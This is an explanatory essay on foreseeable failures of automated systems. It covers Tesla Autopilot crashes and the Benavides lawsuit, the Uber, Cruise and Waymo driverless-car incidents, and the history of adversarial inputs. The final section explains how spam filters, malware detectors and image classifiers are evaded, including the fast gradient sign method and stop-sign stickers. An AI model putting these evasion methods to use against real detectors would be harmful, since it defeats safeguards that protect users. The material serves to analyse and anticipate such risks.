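Real crashes look much like this. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, analyzes Autopilot crashes. For 109 crashes in which a Tesla hit something ahead of it, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. They could also determine how the driver responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not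 at all. In the example above, one second of braking would only have cut the speed from 70 to about 54 mph. Because the analysis covers only crashes, it doesn't show how often drivers looked up in time.

### What was known before Autopilot

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in regular steps and respond to its occasional double jumps. He reported in 1948 that the volunteers missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half hour.

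Lisanne Bainbridge drew on this work in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper mostly about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, and then ask a person to supervise the machine. Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The operator's skills also fade from lack of use, yet the operator must take over when things are going wrong and the job is hardest.

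In a 2010 review of later experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that both experts and novices became complacent, especially when they had other tasks to attend to, and that practice alone didn't prevent it. If that is right, telling drivers to pay attention is a weak precaution.

Google's experience was a much more specific warning to carmakers than research on radar operators and control rooms. In 2012 it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, on condition that they paid full attention. Google reported in October 2015 that one of them had turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. It concluded that people trust such technology very quickly once they see it work, and gave up on the product to develop cars that need no driver. Tesla released Autosteer to its customers in the same month as Google's report, so by then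 there was a published warning about this exact kind of product, on the roads where people would mostly use it.

### From Williston to the recall

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Model S near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot set at 74 mph. A truck turned across the highway, and the car drove into the side of its trailer, killing Brown. According to EHS Today (2017), Brown had held the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes Autopilot was on. The car's emergency braking system did not warn Brown or brake, as Habib recorded in *Investigation PE 16-007*, NHTSA's report on the crash.

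NHTSA closed that investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. Its investigators noted that Tesla, while developing Autopilot, had considered that drivers might get distracted or use it in unsuitable conditions, and had built in countermeasures. This helped Tesla at the time, but it also means that Tesla had foreseen this kind of misuse. The remaining dispute was over whether the countermeasures were good enough.

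The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, thought they were not. In its report on the crash, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the board blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and Brown for relying too much on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting Brown disengage from driving for so long. Among other things, it recommended that carmakers limit these systems to their operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and conditions they were designed for, and find better ways to sense whether the driver is paying attention.

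The board sent its recommendations to six carmakers, and Tesla did not respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla had already tightened its warnings in September 2016. After that change, a driver who ignored repeated alerts could not use Autosteer again until the car was parked. But Tesla still used hands-on-wheel sensing to gauge attention, and drivers could turn on Autopilot in conditions it wasn't designed for.

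In March 2018 a Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, who had probably been playing a game on a phone. The NTSB again raised driver monitoring and the design domain as safety issues, and added insufficient federal oversight. A year later Jeremy Banner died in Delray Beach, Florida, when his Model 3, on Autopilot, drove under a truck crossing the road, much as Brown's car had. The fatal Key Largo crash that led to the *Benavides* trial followed in April 2019.

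NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles, and widened it in June 2022 (NHTSA, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, 2022). On December 12, 2023, after discussing the findings with the agency, Tesla recalled about two million cars. Tesla conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with more effective warnings.

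The agency gave its own conclusions in April 2024, in NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Investigators had reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
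| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left it | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road | 111 | 0 |

Fourteen people died in the 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it heavily but did little to check that they were watching the road, and wrote that this "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". The agency also compared Autopilot with other Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier. The other systems it tested let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed, whereas Tesla's Autosteer resisted and switched off, which can discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. Other carmakers also tended to use names containing words such as "assist", while the agency thought the name Autopilot suggests that the driver is not in control.

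NHTSA based its finding on what happened in each crash and did not show that Autopilot makes crashes more frequent overall. It considered the true crash rate uncertain because Tesla's cars mostly report a crash automatically only if an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to police.

The recall may not have solved the problem. NHTSA opened an investigation into the remedy on the same day it closed the original one. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and states that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily undo it. Tesla still had not restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

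### What NHTSA could have required earlier

Collecting data would have been the easiest step. NHTSA did not order companies to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems until June 2021, five years after Williston. An order in 2017 might have exposed the pattern of frontal crashes years earlier. Of the 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022 that NHTSA later analysed in detail, 143 were frontal collisions.

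NHTSA could also have pressed for a recall without a new law, because the 1975 truck-wheel ruling already covered foreseeable misuse. The precautions existed too. By 2018 Cadillac was selling the CT6, whose driver-assistance system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's eyes. A binding standard was another option, though American standards take years to write. A United Nations regulation, which European countries apply and the United States does not, requires lane-keeping systems to warn drivers who take their hands off the wheel for more than 15 seconds.

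NHTSA had a reasonable case for waiting in early 2017. It knew of very few deaths, and restricting Autopilot might have led to more deaths if the system made ordinary driving safer. Waiting had become hard to defend by March 2019, when Banner died in nearly the same way as Brown. Tesla says that NHTSA rejected the NTSB's recommendations in a June 2020 letter.

### The Key Largo crash and the evidence of notice

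On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

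McGee accepted that a driver looking ahead could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which is about 11 seconds at that speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible alert and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the collision.

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Besides general research on attention, their evidence that Tesla had notice included the NTSB's recommendations from 19 months earlier and Tesla's own manual, which reserved Autosteer for highways and limited-access roads, although Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. They also had a German survey commissioned by Tesla, in which 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

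The most specific evidence concerned McGee himself. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he was inattentive. He frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. He had already received one strikeout on the final drive. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that Tesla had not significantly restricted his use of the feature. These records are weaker notice than a complaint that an employee has read, since perhaps nobody at Tesla had looked at them. But Tesla had designed the strikeouts, so it clearly expected some drivers to be inattentive.

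The plaintiffs also relied on statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. In 2016 Musk called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem". Shortly before the crash, he suggested that monitoring drivers would add little once a system was much more reliable than a person, though he expected Tesla to keep checking for hands on the wheel for at least six months. There was no evidence that McGee had heard any of the statements, and he said they had not affected his decision to buy the car.

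In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury decide whether the design was defective and the warnings inadequate. According to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, she also excluded most of the plaintiffs' evidence about other Tesla crashes. On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

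### The case for Tesla

After the trial, Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark on a road he drove every week, and had stopped at that sign dozens of times by pressing the brake. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. He admitted that watching the road was his job. People crash at that junction without Autopilot, and one of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. In a separate fatal crash in Texas, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, as Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports.

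This argument is serious, and the jury largely accepted it by giving McGee two-thirds of the blame. But it doesn't show that Autopilot made no difference. McGee testified that he expected the car to avoid hitting a parked vehicle, and a driver who believes that has less reason to leave a dropped phone on the floor. The fact that his hands were on the wheel supports the argument, but it also shows the weakness the NTSB had asked carmakers to fix, because the sensor registered him as engaged while he was looking at the floor. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought the 2023 recall remedy would probably have prevented the crash, because the car would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day.

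Tesla also relied on industry custom. By its count, more than 70 models had driver-assistance systems in 2019, and only the Cadillac CT6 used geofencing, which restricted the system to approved roads. Cadillac had a special reason to do this because its system let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Only four cars used cameras to monitor drivers. Under SAE's guidance, the driver decided where to use a Level 2 system. Tesla argued that if its design was defective, so was nearly every other driver-assistance system on sale.

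Industry custom is stronger evidence on emergency braking than on the other alleged defects. In 2019, emergency braking systems reacted to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. NHTSA's tests discouraged alerts for vehicles outside that lane, because false alarms can cause crashes and teach drivers to ignore warnings. Tesla said its car had detected the Tahoe only in a "shadow mode" that collected data and could not brake. The plaintiffs did not identify any car that would have stopped.

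The argument is weaker when applied to where drivers could use Autopilot. Tesla said its cameras followed lane markings, not maps, so geofencing would have added little. But the car already capped Autopilot at 45 mph on roads like Card Sound Road, which suggests it could distinguish them from highways. A whole industry can also be careless, as when tugs went to sea without radios. And the safety board had specifically asked Tesla to limit Autopilot to suitable roads, so Tesla could not easily claim that people only thought of the idea later.

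The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, focuses mainly on hindsight. Under Florida law, juries must judge a product by the state of the art when it was made. The groups argue that in a fast-moving industry, jurors will see a feature that is common today and assume that a careful company would have had it years ago. NHTSA published its criticism of Autopilot five years after the Key Largo crash, so that finding can't itself count as notice, but the 2017 recommendations and McGee's strikeouts can because they came before the crash.

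The Chamber of Commerce also worries about incentives. The plaintiffs didn't claim that every car needs geofencing and a driver camera, only that a car with Autopilot does. Tesla might therefore have faced less risk of lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance at all, even if such features save lives. The groups also say that almost any safety feature will embolden some reckless people. That is true, but unlike a seat belt, Autopilot takes over most of the driving while still depending on the driver's attention. The main question is whether it saves lives overall, and the gaps in Tesla's crash data make that very hard to settle.

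### Damages and the appeal

The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla's 33% share was $42.57 million. Insurance Journal reports that $19.5 million of this was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had settled separately. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it.

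Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Judge Bloom based the cap on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which puts it at $387 million, above the award. If the cap were based only on Tesla's share, it would be $127.7 million, and the award would exceed it. The Chamber cites a 2023 Florida Supreme Court decision that used the smaller figure. It also argues that the US Constitution may limit punitive damages to the amount of Tesla's share, about $43 million.

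Some of Tesla's supporters oppose any punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that such damages are for conduct close to manslaughter, not for a company that followed industry standards and kept improving its warnings. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages on similar facts, over the Delray Beach crash. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the verdict.

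The two sides also argued over the crash data. Tesla said the plaintiffs had falsely told jurors there was a cover-up, and that the judge had earlier found no bad faith. But according to Electrek, she sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

Even if the $242 million verdict against Tesla survives, it may not help most people harmed by this failure mode, because they are usually the drivers. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking.

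Tesla has settled many of the other cases. In September 2026 it settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in 2023 when a Model S with Autopilot on hit a fire engine in California. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the terms are confidential. Any internal evidence of what Tesla knew will therefore probably stay private too.

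## Driverless cars in situations their designers left out

Unlike a driver-assistance system, a driverless car has no person to take over when it can't handle a situation, so its developer has to anticipate situations where a human driver would improvise. No developer can list every such situation, but the best-documented failures of these cars involved ones that are not hard to think of in advance: a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, a person trapped under a car after a collision, and stopped school buses.

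### From the sensors to the brakes

An automated driving system senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Software then classifies each object it detects, for instance as a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. Next it predicts where each object will go, based on the object's recent movement and what objects of that class usually do. Finally it plans a path and operates the steering, accelerator and brakes. The system repeats this cycle many times a second.

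Suppose two people carry a sofa across a road at night, a situation the developer never considered. The sensors will probably detect them, because a sofa reflects laser light about as well as a car does. The classifier is more likely to fail. If its training data contained no people carrying sofas, it may label them "vehicle" or "unknown". The prediction software then applies its rules for that class, and vehicles usually travel along a lane, not across it. The planner therefore predicts no collision and doesn't slow the car. When the sofa is directly ahead, only hard braking will help, and the developer may have restricted it to avoid false alarms. Every part has worked as designed, so the developer will find the problem only by testing a similarly unusual case.

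### The long tail

Most driving consists of a few common situations, such as following another car or stopping at a red light. The rest consists of a huge number of rare situations, which engineers call the long tail.

Suppose a car mishandles a situation that comes up once in 20 million miles on average. If the developer tests the car for 5 million miles, there is a 78% chance (e^(−5/20)) that it never encounters the situation. To have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, the developer would have to test for about 60 million miles. If the developer then puts 3,000 cars into service and each drives 100 miles a day, the fleet will encounter the situation about every 67 days.

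Suppose there are 100 such situations, all equally rare. The 5 million test miles will reveal about 22 of them. Even if the developer fixes all 22, the fleet will run into one of the other 78 slightly more than once a day.

Deaths are even rarer. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. The figure holds only if the software stays the same throughout, but developers change it constantly.

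Test mileage alone can't rule out a rare failure, but developers can also stage rare situations on a closed track or in a simulator. Rarity is therefore a good excuse for a failure only if nobody could reasonably have thought of staging the situation, and it doesn't excuse failures in situations that test cars meet every week.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. An Uber test car in autonomous mode hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's record of the six seconds before the crash.

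| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown", predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
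| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, found it could no longer steer round her, and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown somebody moving steadily across the road. It also had no rule that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross. It could have inferred from her movement that she was crossing, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

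Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard. The human operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. If braking up to that limit could no longer prevent the collision, the car would not brake hard just to make it less severe. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph if it had started braking up to the limit 1.2 seconds before impact and the braking had built up as quickly as Uber later allowed.

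The Volvo that Uber had converted came with its own emergency braking system. Uber switched it off in autonomous mode because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

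The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and had spent 34% of the driving time looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Uber knew of the problem, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Yet it seldom checked the video from inside its cars, and in autumn 2017 it had removed the second operator from each car, which let it run more cars. Its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager.

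Pedestrians often cross away from crosswalks, and Uber knew this. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber had trained operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and it relied on them to handle such crossings. After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for jaywalking and to keep an object's past positions. In a simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

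Herzberg had taken methamphetamine and was crossing unlawfully in front of an approaching car, which the NTSB listed as contributing factors. A prototype is also bound to make mistakes, as Uber could say in its defense, but Raji and Dobbe (2024) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that this makes the safeguards around it more important. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

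### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran cars with nobody on board. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane, which hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then drove forward and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

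*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. After the collision, the software tried to reach a "minimal risk condition", which here meant pulling over out of traffic. This makes sense after a minor side collision, which is how the software had classified this one. It had stopped tracking the woman reliably about two seconds before impact, and the body of the car hid much of her from the lidar. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software didn't identify them. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could connect. It might have continued for 100 feet if her body had not made a wheel slip, which triggered a different safety rule.

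The car had also missed chances to avoid hitting her. It sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she walked across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be clear in time, although California law requires drivers to slow down for anyone in a crosswalk. Nearly five seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. When she landed in its lane, the car could still have avoided her by braking immediately.

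Cruise's defence was that nobody could have foreseen the accident. Its engineering consultants concluded that the car could not have predicted it, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Some employees called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, described the accident as the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles.

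Cruise is right that this specific event, a pedestrian thrown in from the next lane, is very rare. But a person may end up under a car after almost any collision with a pedestrian, and the precaution is the same however they got there. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the car should wait for remote confirmation before moving after such a crash. Cruise's own consultants conceded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and checked before driving on. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November and told NHTSA that with its new software the car would have stayed still. It found this fix within about a month of the crash, so the dragging, at least, looks preventable.

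Stranded Cruise cars had repeatedly blocked streets that summer, and Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism may have encouraged a design that got cars out of the way quickly. But a short wait after hitting something that might be a person would have added little to the congestion.

### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. According to the law firm's report, staff who briefed regulators that day planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event instead of describing it. Poor internet connections probably spoiled the video in three of the meetings, and nobody at those meetings mentioned the dragging aloud. Senior staff were preoccupied with showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting, and the law firm found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead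 officials.

That conclusion looks generous. Koopman advises readers to assume that both investigations present Cruise as favourably as possible. He also notes that Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Two senior employees had approved a draft of the one-day report that did not mention it. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

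California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Cruise acknowledged that one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging. The rest of the fleet had kept driving in the three weeks between the dragging and the suspension. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### School buses, 2025 and 2026

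American drivers must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car going around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened an investigation that October. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that schools in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

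Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped for school buses before driving past them, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This suggests the software usually detected the bus but misjudged when it could proceed.

Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on November 17, 2025, and filed a formal recall on December 10. The recall covered 3,067 cars, according to Wilson (2026) in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. Waymo reported no collisions in its filing (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

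The update apparently didn't solve the problem. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a "recall query" covering 2,895 cars, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query remains open. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after November 17, 2025. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is consistent with NHTSA's count, since the later incidents may have happened before March, and a car can break the rule without being cited.

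Stopped school buses were the easiest of the three situations to foresee. School buses run all over the country on every school day, and learner drivers study the rule about stopping for them. The tablet in Uber's 2018 test cars let operators log events of interest, and the NTSB gives a stopped school bus as its example. Developers can stage the rule's complications, such as exceptions for divided roads, on a test track. After October 2025 Waymo also had notice that its own cars were getting the rule wrong. Until it had shown that the remedy worked, it could have routed them away from buses at loading times or required remote staff to approve each pass.

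### Permission to drive

When Uber began testing in Arizona, the state required very little. A 2015 executive order let companies run automated cars without applying, with or without a person inside, as long as someone could direct the car if necessary. A new order, issued 17 days before Herzberg's death, required developers of cars with nobody inside to state in writing that their cars met certain conditions. The state had no process for checking these statements, and Uber didn't have to submit any because its cars carried an operator.

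NHTSA had no safety standard for automated driving. It invited developers to submit self-assessments covering 12 safety topics, but did not require or evaluate them. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate the assessments, and that Arizona require developers to apply before testing and include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. A reviewer who asked Uber for such a plan would probably have learned that the company had removed the second operator from its test cars.

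California was stricter, requiring Cruise to get one permit from the DMV to run cars without a safety driver and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. But the state relied heavily on the developer's own certification that it had tested the cars and was satisfied they were safe. The regulators also had some warning, because Cruise's cars had repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews. A week after the commission's last approval, one collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger, and the DMV asked Cruise to scale back. Koopman considers these incidents ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early, but they gave much less warning that a car might drag someone.

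A 2017 Texas law allowed driverless cars to operate without a state permit if they were insured, carried a data recorder and could obey traffic law. Waymo's cars in Austin therefore had to be able to stop for school buses, but no state official had to check that they could. Texas has since passed a law requiring state authorisation. None of the three states gave the cars its own driving test, although all three test teenage drivers.

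### Safer on average

Developers reply that their cars crash less than people do. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on comparable roads, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These are the company's own comparisons, but they cover a lot of driving and the differences are large. This is probably the most important evidence for a regulator deciding whether to allow driverless cars at all.

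Cruise made a similar argument with much less data. After the October crash, its chief executive decided to keep the fleet running, calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and citing the company's overall safety record. But Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so Cruise's five million miles were far too few to estimate reliably how often its cars would kill someone.

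Even a good overall record doesn't settle whether a particular failure was foreseeable. A surgeon with an excellent survival rate can still be negligent for leaving a sponge in a patient. Under the Carroll Towing formula, the overall record is relevant if a precaution would have kept safer cars off the road, because the injuries those cars would have prevented then count as part of the precaution's burden. Waiting for a stopped school bus, or staying put after hitting a pedestrian, would not have kept the cars off the road.

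Crash rates also leave out dangerous failures that happen not to cause a crash, such as a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus when no child is crossing.

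## Inputs crafted to mislead a model

An adversarial input is an input crafted to make a model err. Anyone who gains from a model's mistakes can search for such an input and then reuse it. The developer of a driverless car can estimate how long the car will take to meet a rare situation by chance, but that kind of estimate doesn't apply when an attacker is searching for a weakness. A weakness that ordinary users would hit once in a billion tries can cause harm in the first week if someone looks for it, so a low failure rate in normal use is weak evidence that a system is safe from attack.

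### Warnings from spam filters

Spam filters were among the first models that people attacked for money. A typical filter of the early 2000s gave each word a weight, high if the word was common in spam and low if it was common in ordinary mail, and blocked any message whose total was too high. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues described spam filtering as a game in which the spammer sees how the filter behaves and then makes the changes that take the least effort to get a message through. Filters not designed for this got much worse once the spammer adapted. They proposed training a filter to account for the spammer's best response.

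A year later Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek measured how small those changes could be by padding spam with words that are common in legitimate mail. With 150 extra words or fewer, half of the blocked messages got past the filter. If the spammer could first send test messages to see which ones got through, 30 words were enough.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues made the search for misleading inputs systematic in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they presented in 2013 and posted online in 2017. Their method calculates which small changes to an input most quickly lower the model's score for how malicious it is, makes them, and repeats. They tried it on detectors of malicious PDF files, among others, and proposed that designers use it to test classifiers before attackers did. Developers therefore had a published warning about these attacks, and a way to test for them,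 from 2013.

In 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber added harmless text from a video game to malicious programs and got nearly nine in ten of them past Cylance's antivirus software, which relied on a trained model. Lowd and Meek had described essentially the same attack 14 years earlier.

### Why tiny changes work

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that image-recognition networks had the same weakness. For every network and image they tried, they found a nearly identical image that the network got wrong. The school bus misclassified as an ostrich, which Erdélyi and Erdélyi later cited as an unforeseeable failure, comes from this paper.

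Random noise does far less harm than crafted changes. In one experiment, a network still got half of a set of handwritten digits right after so much random noise was added that people could hardly read them. Crafted changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. Images crafted against one network also often fooled others, including some trained on entirely different examples. Keeping a model secret therefore gives limited protection, because an attacker can develop the attack on a substitute.

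Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a model labels grey photographs of 100 by 100 pixels, so it has 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "dog" if the total is above zero. The weights are 0.01 in size on average, some positive and some negative. A photograph of a dog scores 0.6. An attacker now darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only about 0.0001, but they all push the same way:

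10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

The score falls from 0.6 to −0.4, and the model no longer labels the picture "dog", although nobody would notice a 1% change in brightness. If the attacker had picked the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.01. This is why testing with blurry or noisy pictures doesn't reveal the problem. Larger images make it worse because invisible changes add up over more pixels.

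A neural network is more complicated than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that it behaves enough like one for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates the change η to add to an image:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's learned numbers. J measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, gives the rate at which J rises as each pixel gets brighter. The method keeps only the sign of each rate and changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases J. This takes one pass through the network, so it needs very little computation.

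Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits in ways that were visible but left the digits easy to read. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They also tested adversarial training, which adds new images crafted to mislead the network to its training data, and it cut the error rate on such images to 17.9%. Training on randomly altered images instead left the error rate on the misleading images between 86% and 91%.

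Researchers still disagree about why these attacks work. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the central assumption of the linear explanation, that a network acts like a weighted sum in the small region between an image and its altered copy. The assumption was false, and the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. In the same year, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on patterns that help predict the label but that people can't see and an attacker can easily alter. The cause matters for finding a cure but much less for foreseeability, because a developer who reads that an attack works on every network tested doesn't need to know why it works to foresee the risk.

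### Altered road signs

An attacker can't edit the pixels a car's camera records, so they have to alter the physical object in a way that works across different distances, angles and light. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues did this by putting a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But they had trained the classifier themselves, and it only labeled signs. A car also has to find the sign in the scene, and may have a map that shows the junction.

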